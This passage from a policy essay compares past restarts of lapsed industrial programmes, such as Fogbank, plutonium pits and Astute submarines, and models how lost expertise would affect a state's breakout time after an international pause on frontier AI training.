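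In March 2007 engineers found that the final batches of new Fogbank were faulty. The agency declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for all its laboratories and factories, but the first refurbished warhead still missed its September deadline. Y-12 was producing good Fogbank by the spring of 2008, and the warhead followed that September, a year late.

"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 Los Alamos article summarised in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret Nobody Can*, explains the fault. The new team had reconstructed the process from historical records and carried it out in a modern plant, which purified the material better than the old one had. But a later manufacturing step depended on an impurity that the old process had happened to leave behind. The original makers had not known this, and had had similar failures of their own.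 Their records did not mention the impurity because nobody had measured or controlled it. Once investigators understood its role, the new team added the right amount deliberately.

GAO wrote that the agency "had lost knowledge" of how to make Fogbank, and people usually tell the story that way. The agency denied it. In answers that appear in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it insisted that it had never lost the recipe, though retirements had made it harder to rebuild the plant. Both are partly right, because the agency did have a recipe, but the recipe had never included a crucial impurity that nobody had noticed. Retired staff might have noticed that something about the new material looked different, but they could not have warned their successors about the impurity, just as the laser builders in Collins's study could not have told visitors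 to keep the wire short.

The decision to restart came in 2000, the new plant opened in about 2006, and it produced good material in 2008. These dates suggest that the agency took about six years to get a plant and two years to learn to use it, which was the time it had originally allowed for learning. GAO noted that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's one-year delay.

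Benkard's retention rate would leave about a ten-thousandth of the original experience after those 19 years without production. Even if nearly all of it had been lost, a mostly new team with patchy records needed only about two years in a working plant. The team had some earlier practice in the pilot plant, though, and help from three weapons laboratories, which a more ordinary project would not have had.

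The trouble with Fogbank cost an extra $69 million. Fixing the production problems cost $22 million, and the revived work on a substitute cost $23 million. The remaining $24 million kept the Texas warhead assembly plant on standby, and its technicians in practice, until the Tennessee plant could make the material. Keeping a training cluster on standby while engineers relearned their jobs would also cost money.

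Supporters of new warhead designs used the Fogbank episode to argue that the country could not maintain its old warheads indefinitely. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, argues instead that Fogbank needed only some attention and that existing programmes can look after the stockpile. The campaigners are right that a determined effort solved the problem, but they give little weight to the agency's having identified the risk eight years earlier and still missed its deadline.

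In a less famous case from the same audit, the agency was refurbishing the B61 bomb and found that it apparently could not reuse an old material that nobody made any longer. It tried to develop a replacement, but ran $11 million over budget and could not manufacture it. Then it learned that it had been designing for a condition, specified in the 1960s, that the military no longer cared about. Without that requirement, the old material was good enough, and the agency took what it needed from bombs it was dismantling. It never recovered the ability to make the material because it no longer needed to.

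### Plutonium pits

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made more than a thousand pits a year at its height. Production stopped in 1989, after the FBI raided the plant over suspected environmental crimes, and never resumed there. In 1996 the government chose Los Alamos, which had made all the country's pits until 1952, to recover the ability to make them, on a much smaller scale.

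The Los Alamos project grew far beyond what its managers had expected, even though the laboratory had drawings, people who worked with plutonium every day and a building designed for it. A 2003 article by Los Alamos National Laboratory describes "extensive detective work" to understand "both the art and the science" of making modern pits. Between 1998 and 2002 the laboratory built nine development pits and tested them exhaustively. In 2003 it produced the first pit made entirely by approved methods.

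The government did not accept a Los Alamos pit for use in a warhead until June 2007. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, scientists and engineers had spent the previous four years showing that its pits were equivalent to those from Rocky Flats. They could not test one by exploding it, and this was the first pit the country had manufactured for the stockpile without such a test. The first acceptable pit therefore came eleven years after the decision, and the laboratory spent roughly the last third of that time trying to prove that a pit it could already make would work.

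Los Alamos had spent heavily to recover the skill of making plutonium pits, but it produced only about thirty over the next few years and then stopped. In 2013 its director halted most work in the plutonium building because of weaknesses in criticality safety, the discipline of preventing accidental chain reactions. A shortage of specialists in that field was part of the problem. The laboratory did not make another pit for the stockpile until October 2024, after a gap of more than a decade, and that pit was for a different warhead.

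GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) describes a much more ambitious current goal of 80 pits a year, 30 from Los Alamos and 50 from a plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The law set a deadline of 2030, but Defense Daily reported in 2023 that the National Nuclear Security Administration expected to reach that rate in about 2036. The Savannah River plant's opening has now slipped to 2035, according to SRS Watch's *GAO* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a later audit.

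In April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" pit production (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*). He was still aiming for 80 pits a year by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a South Carolina plant that will not open until 2035. According to GAO, the agency had also not produced a full cost estimate that met the auditors' standards, though it had once promised to finish one in 2025.

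Lost skill was a large part of the problem up to 2003 but is a much smaller part of the present delay. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) covers the agency's 28 biggest construction projects, including the plutonium plants. By June 2025, the 16 already under construction were a combined $4.8 billion over budget and 30 years behind schedule, and a uranium plant at Y-12 accounted for most of both overruns. The usual causes were poor management by contractors, poor work by their suppliers and rising prices. Y-12 had built no new factory for 30 years, so its trouble managing a large nuclear construction project could fairly be called a loss of skill. But GAO has had the Department of Energy's contract management on its high-risk list since 1990, so it is doubtful that the department had that skill in the first place.

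### Plutonium-238 for spacecraft

Plutonium-238, a form of plutonium that can't be used in bombs, gives off steady heat that generates electricity for spacecraft too far from the sun for solar panels. The United States stopped making it in 1988, when it shut down the reactors at Savannah River. For years it could rely on its stock and purchases from Russia, but Russia stopped deliveries in about 2009. Congress then turned down several requests for money to restart production, and work began in earnest only around 2012, when NASA agreed to pay.

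After a 27-year halt in production, and with NASA spending about $15 million a year, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee produced its first 50 grams of plutonium-238 at the end of 2015. A Mars rover carries nearly a hundred times as much. The first shipment of half a kilogram came in 2023, and the target was 1.5 kilograms a year by 2026.

Chemists understood the process throughout. They put neptunium, a related metal, into a reactor and then separate out the plutonium, and Oak Ridge had continued to make other rare isotopes in a similar way. Its engineers still had to develop new targets to hold the neptunium, because they were using small research reactors instead of the huge ones at Savannah River. They also had to share the research reactors with other users. In 2017, officials listed hiring and training staff, reactor time and scaling up the chemistry among the obstacles to full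 production. A lack of skills therefore partly explains the slow growth after 2015, but most of the 27-year delay was due to a lack of funding.

### Britain's Astute submarines

The Astute programme is the strongest evidence that lost skill can be the main cause of a delay. Britain ordered its first Vanguard missile submarine in 1986 and did not order a new design again until 1997, when it ordered three Astute attack submarines. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness launched the last Vanguard boat in 1998 and started building the first Astute in 2001. By then its workforce had fallen from about 13,000 to about 3,000.

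Welders and fitters had been idle for only two or three years, but designers had gone much longer without a new submarine to design, and many had left. The Ministry of Defence had cut its own submarine experts because it thought private industry would manage the risks better. The prime contractor it chose, GEC-Marconi, had bought the yard in 1995 and had never led the design of a submarine. The yard also switched to three-dimensional design software, expecting to save money, but found it very hard to use for something as crowded as a submarine.

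By 2003 the contract was in such difficulty that the ministry and BAE Systems, which had taken over the yard, renegotiated it and shared the extra cost. They also brought in Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing and building submarines. Its staff helped with the software and with managing the work. By 2009 the first three boats were 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over budget. HMS Astute joined the Navy in 2010.

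In 2011 analysts at RAND, a research organisation, published a study of the programme for the Ministry of Defence. They gave a lot of weight to the gap in design work and the ministry's loss of expertise, and recommended a steady flow of orders. Their explanation fits the facts, although they were in effect advising a customer that wanted to know how to sustain an industry. An unrealistic price and untried software would have caused trouble even for an experienced yard, but an experienced yard or customer would have been more likely to recognise that the price was unrealistic.

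### Stinger missiles

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Pentagon had not bought any for about 18 years, and it soon gave hundreds to Ukraine. Raytheon, the manufacturer, still ran a small production line for a foreign customer. In May the Army ordered 1,300 more for about $625 million.

Greg Hayes, then Raytheon's chief executive, had told investors in April that some parts for the Stinger missile were no longer on the market and engineers would have to redesign electronics in its seeker. The following year Wes Kremer, who ran the missile business, said the first deliveries would come 30 months after the order, largely because of the time needed to set up the factory and train people. Workers were taking old test equipment out of storage, and Raytheon had called back retired employees in their seventies to show new ones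 how to build a Stinger by hand.

Newer methods could have replaced some of the handwork, but the changed missile would have had to be qualified again, which might have taken longer than teaching people the old way. The obsolete skill was therefore still valuable, and Raytheon could recover it because enough retired workers were alive and willing to help. Without them, the restart would probably have taken months longer. Even with all of them back, Raytheon could not have built the missiles without the missing electronics.

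### Two reactors

Restarts that go well attract less attention. Kyushu Electric, a Japanese power company, shut down the first reactor at its Sendai plant for a routine inspection in May 2011, two months after the Fukushima disaster, and could not turn it back on while Japan rewrote its safety rules. The company applied to restart under the new rules in July 2013 and spent the next two years on upgrades, inspections and a court case. It started the reactor on 11 August 2015 and was supplying electricity three days later. A leak in the cooling system delayed full power by several days, but the reactor was back in commercial operation within a month.

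Hardly any of the four-year delay came from operators forgetting their jobs. They were returning to the same reactor they had run before. Staff had stayed on the site, maintained the equipment and practised on simulators, which copy a control room closely enough to rehearse emergencies.

Browns Ferry 1, in Alabama, was idle much longer. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) shut down all three reactors there in 1985 because of safety problems. It restarted Unit 2 in 1991 and Unit 3 in 1995, but did not start work on Unit 1 until 2002, when it decided it needed the power. Workers replaced much of the piping and cabling, and the reactor started up on schedule in May 2007, after about $1.8 billion of work. It then had several unplanned shutdowns in its first few months. TVA had staff who knew this type of reactor thoroughly because they were running the other two.

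### Longer gaps did not mean longer restarts

In the table, idle time runs from the end of production to the decision to restart, and restart time runs from that decision to the first usable result. For Astute, idle time is the time between orders for new designs. The last column is a judgment based on the histories above, since nobody has measured lost skill separately in any of these cases.

| Programme | Idle | Restart | Cost | Main causes of delay | Part played by lost skill |
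|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | 11 years | 8 years | $69 million over budget | Late building, interrupted funding, unknown impurity | Large in the last two years |
| Plutonium pits | 7 years | 11 years for one pit, longer for volume production | No full estimate | Proof without testing, buildings, management | Large until 2003, smaller since |
| Plutonium-238 | about 24 years | about 3 years for 50 grams | About $15 million a year at first | Money, reactor time, chemistry at scale | Small to moderate |
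| Astute | 11 years | 13 years, nearly 5 of them late | £1.35 billion over budget | Design, management, new software | Large, perhaps the main cause |
| Stinger | about 18 years | 30 months expected | $625 million for 1,300 missiles | Obsolete parts, factory set-up, training | Moderate |
| Sendai 1 | 2 years | 2 years | Mostly safety upgrades | Licensing | Very small |
| Browns Ferry 1 | 17 years | 5 years | $1.8 billion | Replacing old equipment | Small |

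If anything, programmes with longer gaps tended to restart faster. The three with gaps of 17 years or more restarted in five years or less, while pits, Fogbank and Astute had shorter gaps and took at least eight. This does not show that waiting helps. Submarines take a long time to build in any case, and a few grams of plutonium are much easier to produce than a certified warhead part. With only seven cases, such differences easily outweigh any effect of the gap.

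What people did during the gap seems to have mattered more than its length. Staff at Browns Ferry were running the neighbouring reactors, those at Oak Ridge were making other isotopes, and those at Raytheon were filling a foreign order. The Fogbank programme had no comparable work, and its engineers had the most trouble understanding what they were making. Pits fit this explanation less well, since Los Alamos handled plutonium throughout. Its staff knew the metal but had to rediscover how to make pits to the required standard.

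Restart time also depended on whether the team was repeating earlier work or designing something new. Sendai's operators went back to running the same reactor, while Barrow's designers had to produce a new design of submarine with a new tool and a new division of responsibility. Barrow is the only case where lost skill may have been the main cause of the delay.

Except for the Stinger, all these programmes also restarted in peacetime, under ordinary budgets and rules. Governments in a hurry can restart programmes faster, as the Americans did when they resumed underground nuclear testing in 1961. So the table is probably a poor guide to how fast a state would restart after deciding to break an agreement.

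### Which restarts people study

The American auditors wrote about Fogbank because a congressional subcommittee had asked whether the agency was managing its refurbishments properly. Committees rarely ask this about work that is going well, so the published record may over-represent restarts that went badly. Suppose that 20 out of 100 restarts go badly, and that researchers publish detailed studies of 80 per cent of the failures but only 5 per cent of the successes. There would then be 16 studies of failures and 4 of successes, and a reader relying on them would put the failure rate at 80 per cent instead of 20.

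Another bias works in the opposite direction, because a sample of completed restarts leaves out every capability that people tried to recover and gave up on. Some programmes never restart because the people in charge decide that it would be too hard and buy a substitute or change the requirement. We know about the B61 material only because it came up in an audit of something else.

People who explain a delay also have their own interests. An agency that has let experts go would prefer to blame the difficulty of building anything new, as the nuclear agency did over Fogbank. Contractors who want steady orders have reason to blame gaps in the work. Dates and itemised costs are more reliable evidence, so the Fogbank audit is more useful than the argument over whether anyone forgot anything.

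### What carries over to AI training

Like Fogbank production, AI training depends on a small number of experts and on details that nobody wrote down. A training run could easily contain something like Fogbank's impurity. Suppose a company's filter failed to remove near-duplicate web pages from the training data for its best old model, and the repetition happened to help the model learn certain facts. A restarted team with a better filter would remove more of the duplicates and get a slightly worse model, with nothing in the records to explain why. A new version of a software library might do similar damage by correcting a small error that the old settings happened to suit.

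The training team would be in a much better position to find the cause than the engineers at Y-12, who could not run the 1980s plant beside the new one. The team could run the old software on the old data, then introduce the changes one at a time until the result got worse. This advantage depends on having kept the old data and software, and chips that can still run them, and it shrinks as runs become too expensive to repeat.

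Much of what slowed the other programmes has no close equivalent in AI training. Developers don't have to make toxic or radioactive material, or wait for a regulator to approve an earthquake-proof building. They can test a finished model within days, rather than argue for years about whether it is equivalent to an older one. Raytheon had to keep building Stingers the old way to avoid requalifying them, but a state training a prohibited model could change any part of its method immediately.

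Suppliers are a partial exception. If a pause lasted long enough for chip and network makers to drop their old products, a state could run short of spare parts, much as Raytheon did. But clusters that kept running existing models would need those parts throughout the pause, so somebody would probably keep making them.

Without the slow physical steps, an AI restart should be faster than most of those in the table. But slow steps can also give staff time to relearn. The Fogbank team was supposed to practise in the pilot plant while builders finished the new one, so that much of the relearning would not delay the restart. A state with its chips already installed and powered would have no such waiting period.

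An AI programme restarting after a training pause also could not borrow another country's experts as easily as Britain's submarine programme did. Electric Boat could help at Barrow because the United States had never stopped building submarines. If every major power observed the pause, no foreign company would have a team that had lawfully kept training frontier models.

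## How much lost skill would add to breakout time

The last premise of the decay argument is that relearning would take longer than the other steps of a breakout. Whether it holds depends as much on how long those steps take as on how much people forget, so testing it requires rough estimates of both.

### The breakout formula with decay

Written for a pause of $t$ years, the retention formula with a floor gives the share of its know-how that a team keeps:

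$$R(t) = f + (1-f)e^{-\delta t}$$

Here $f$ is the floor, the part that documents, code and models preserve, and $\delta$ is the yearly rate at which the rest decays. If a team with no retained know-how would need $L_0$ months to learn the job, the restarted team needs

$$L(t) = L_0\,(1 - R(t))$$

Let $H$ be the number of months the state needs to get its chips ready. If the team can relearn in the meantime, then

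$$T_{\text{breakout}} = \max(H, L) + T_{\text{run}}$$

and if it can't start relearning until the chips are running, then

$$T_{\text{breakout}} = H + L + T_{\text{run}}$$

The worked example uses $L_0$ = 18 months, $\delta$ = 0.2 a year, a five-year pause, $H$ = 6 months and a training run of three months. These values are assumptions, and nobody has measured any of them for frontier training. At that decay rate, the team loses 18 per cent a year of the know-how above the floor, compared with the 39 per cent Benkard estimated for Lockheed. The 18 months for $L_0$ is somewhat less than the Fogbank team needed in a working plant.

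With a floor of 0.7, the team retains 81 per cent of its know-how and needs about 3.4 months to recover the rest. With a floor of 0.2, it retains 49 per cent and needs about 9.1 months. If the team relearns while it waits for the chips, the lost skill adds nothing to the nine-month breakout with the higher floor and about 3.1 months with the lower one. If the team can't start relearning until the chips arrive, the full relearning time is added, and breakout takes 12.4 months with the higher floor and 18.1 with the lower one.

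The added time is probably in between, because only some of the relearning needs the large cluster. If half of it does, lost skill adds 1.7 months with the high floor and about 4.6 months with the low one. So losing scale-only skills can delay a breakout even if the files preserve most of the know-how.

The formula for $L$ is crude. It assumes that a team that has lost a fifth of its know-how needs a fifth of the full learning time to recover it. This could overstate the delay, because people usually relearn faster than they first learned, or understate it, if nothing works without the missing fifth.

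### Changing the assumptions

The table gives the relearning time for other floors and pauses, and the resulting delay if the team relearned while the state prepared its chips. The other inputs are unchanged.

| Floor | Pause | Relearning time | Added delay if chips take 1 month | If chips take 6 months | If chips take 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 years | 1.8 months | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
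| 0.7 | 5 years | 3.4 months | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 20 years | 5.3 months | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 3.0 months | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 5.7 months | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 8.8 months | 7.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 years | 4.7 months | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 9.1 months | 8.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 20 years | 14.1 months | 13.1 | 8.1 | 2.1 |

Relearning can never take more than $L_0(1-f)$, however long the pause. With a floor of 0.7, that limit is 5.4 months, so a state that needs six months for its chips would never have to wait for its engineers to relearn. With a floor of 0.2, relearning would take longer than the chips if the pause lasted more than about 2.7 years. The decay rate matters less than the floor. For a five-year pause, using Lockheed's faster decay rate would raise the relearning time from 3.4 to 4.9 months with the high floor, and from 9.1 to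 13.2 months with the low one.

The time needed to get chips varies more than any other term in the formula. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts it at roughly zero for renting a few thousand chips, half a year for buying tens of thousands, and one to two years for building a data centre to hold hundreds of thousands. For the biggest sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power. Those are peacetime projects, and a government in a hurry might build faster. But if a state had to build for two years, even a team starting with no know-how would be ready six months before the data centre.

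The premise probably holds under the MIRI draft, where the chips would already be installed and might need only weeks of rewiring, but it would fail under an agreement that destroyed the data centres. Negotiators can't simply add the delay from lost skill to the delay from missing chips, because the two would largely overlap.

### Chips that multiply during the pause

Other things would shorten breakout while skill was fading. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. If only the leader stops, fewer ideas are left to copy as the gap closes, so the follower takes longer than six months to catch up. With a gap of $G$, research speed $a$, and a share $k$ of the gap that copying closes each month, it would take

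$$T_{\text{catch}} = \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(1 + \frac{kG}{a}\right)$$

if research speed stayed constant. In the full model, research speeds up as chips multiply and models improve, and Gan sets the inputs so that catching up takes 12 months.

If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months. It therefore quadruples every year, which only doubles the speed of research. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would reach the leader's frozen level in 12 months. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74 months.

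This is not quite breakout time, because Gan's follower cheats in secret and only has to match a level its rival has already reached. But extra chips would also help a state that left openly and tried to go further.

The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own work before the follower catches up. As that window shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. In Gan's main example, this happens in month 18.9 of the pause, when the window falls below 6.89 months. That date depends on payoffs and costs Gan chose for illustration. The shrinking of the window is a more robust result because it follows from the growth in chips.

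The assumed growth is realistic for today. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But the assumed growth is too fast for the later years of Plan A, when the world's stock of computing power would double only every one to three years from 2034. An agreement that froze the stock of chips would stop Gan's clock.

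### Adding forgetting to Gan's model

Gan's model does not include forgetting, so safety knowledge can only accumulate. The follower's research speed depends on its chips and on how capable its models are, so a team idle for two years does research as fast as one that never stopped.

One way to account for forgetting is to assume the follower must relearn before it can advance. After a two-year pause with a floor of 0.2, relearning takes 4.7 months under the worked case's other assumptions. More chips arrive in the meantime, so the follower then needs about 4.8 months to catch up instead of 5.74, and the whole attempt takes about 9.5 months. With a floor of 0.7, it takes a little over seven months.

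That would give the leader much more time if its own engineers had not been idle too. Gan allows for a delay before the leader can restart. A one-month delay moves the last date at which cooperation is worthwhile from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. If the leader has forgotten as much as the follower, it also needs 4.7 months to restart, which leaves 4.8 of the 9.5 months to discover the cheating. Without forgetting, it would have had 5.74 months. Equal forgetting therefore makes this agreement slightly less stable, because the number of chips keeps growing while the follower's engineers relearn.

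Forgetting could also permanently slow the follower's research rather than delay its start. It would cancel the growth in chips only if know-how halved every year without levelling off. Even Lockheed lost know-how more slowly than that, by Benkard's estimate.

Forgetting matters more between countries that are nearly equal. A follower that is still six months behind, but has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research, would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause and about 1.2 months two years in. By then, relearning lost skills could take longer than catching up.

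### The dry-tinder criticism of Plan A

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson makes a more alarming version of the argument about chips. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire outside its gates, then fills its streets with dry wooden structures. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, and the wood stands for the computing power the world would keep building while the agreement held back software.

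Davidson estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than without the plan, so one that would have taken a year might take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster and might take less than a day.

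Unused algorithms would also pile up. Companies could research new methods but would have to publish them, and the countries in the deal would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods at once.

Lost skill would barely slow such a breakout, because Plan A keeps researchers in practice and they would need almost no time to relearn. Under an agreement that let skill fade, even the 3.4 months in the worked case would be far longer than Davidson's two weeks.

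Davidson's speeds are probably too high. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong objected that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a project has. More computing power doesn't shorten an experiment that needs a week to give a result. The same would be true of relearning, since a team has to see how one large run goes wrong before it can correct the next. Davidson also accepts that his criticism of Plan A carries little weight for someone who thinks an intelligence explosion without the plan would almost certainly kill everyone, because a faster one could hardly be worse.

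Plan A would destroy the computing hardware if the deal broke down, partly through kill switches that each side controls in its rival's new data centres, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That makes $H$ long again in the breakout formula, though it might not be as long as a full rebuild, since each country could keep its pre-deal chips in storage, out of its rival's reach.

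Davidson doubts that a government would destroy a cheating rival's data centres. If China caught the United States cheating and did so, China would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A country that hesitated for a few days might act too late.

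Davidson leans towards the opposite order, in which governments first freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Researchers would stay in practice, and the shortage of chips, rather than lost skill, would slow a breakout. The drawback is that secret projects can copy software much more easily than chips. He also thinks that progress through more computing power is probably safer, because it allows large models whose reasoning people can read. He isn't sure which approach is better, but notes that governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them.

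Plan A rejects a complete shutdown partly on the grounds that it would be unstable, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. That makes breakout speed more important under a shutdown, which is also where skill would fade most.

### What a rival can know

Lost skill would do little to reassure a state's rivals during a pause, because inspectors can't measure skill the way they can count chips. Suppose that a state needs one month to prepare its chips and three for the training run, and that its engineers can relearn while they wait. After a five-year pause, its breakout would take 6.4 months with a floor of 0.7 and 12.1 months with a floor of 0.2. A rival that can't tell which floor is correct has to prepare for 6.4 months. If the real figure is 12.1, the rival would have nearly six more months to react, but it wouldn't have known that during the pause.

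A rival might also make the opposite mistake and relax because it believed a team had lost its skill. A government that had secretly kept its engineers in practice would have good reason to encourage that belief.

The state itself may overrate its team's skill, as American weapons designers overrated their calculations during the nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958. If a government doesn't realize its team has lost skill, the loss can't deter it from attempting a breakout, though it can still delay one.

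Having a team do a large run would be the most convincing way to measure its skill, but the run would also restore that skill. Without such a run, governments could look at employment records and at how well people handle permitted runs. Gan's model omits uncertainty about a rival's capabilities, and Gan says that including it would require a more complex model.

Lost skill could also make the four months' notice that Finke recommends too long. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips for a frontier run and starts building a data centre. If the outsider matches the fastest construction so far, a member that gives notice then would be free to train just as the outsider finishes building. But the member's engineers may be out of practice, while the outsider's never had to stop. If they need 3.4 months on a large cluster to regain their skill, the member would fall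 behind by about that much. The agreement could require less notice or let members practise during the notice period, though either change would also help a member that left for worse reasons.

### Runs that fail

A restarted team might finish a training run and find that the model is useless. The formula leaves out this risk because it treats lost skill as a delay before a run that succeeds. Suppose each attempt takes three months and has a 50% chance of working. The team would need six months on average, but it would have a 50% chance of finishing in three months and a 12.5% chance of still having no working model after nine.

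A rival can't rely on the average, because the outcome it fears is a quick success. Lost skill makes that rarer, but it is still quite likely. The comparison also favors the rival by assuming that the team learns nothing from a failure. A real team would probably have better odds on its second try, as the Fogbank engineers did once they had found the missing impurity.

The risk of failure might still discourage a government from trying to break out. A state that breaks an agreement faces diplomatic consequences at once, and may provoke its rivals into restarting their own programmes. If it then spent a year on failed training runs, it could end up worse off than if it had stayed in the agreement.

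### Inspectors and safety staff who forget

The inspectors who enforce the pause can lose skill too. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating doubles in two years, as the average time inspectors can take to catch a cheat falls from about 31 months to about 15. They would have to improve while their own memory of frontier training runs was fading.

If inspectors lost know-how at the worked case's rate, with a floor of 0.2, and each discovery cost correspondingly more, cooperation in Gan's example would stop being worthwhile after about 13 or 14 months instead of 18.9. Inspecting monitored runs, as Scher and colleagues propose, would give inspectors some practice, but only on runs below the cap.

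Safety knowledge might fade too. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal pace reduces the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds, and after two years of research about 13 per cent of the original danger remains. If safety knowledge decayed by 18 per cent a year as people left or went without practice, about 18 per cent of the danger would remain after two years. The research would still remove most of the danger, but the remaining danger would be more than 40 per cent greater than in Gan's model.

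Lost know-how could also weaken deterrence. When Gan uses the underlying scenario's much higher risks, including an 80 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. If that knowledge faded, the threat would become less believable.

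A state that broke out would also need its own safety staff to judge whether the new model was safe to use. Those staff might never have examined a model that large, and a government that had already lost months to relearning would be unwilling to wait for them.
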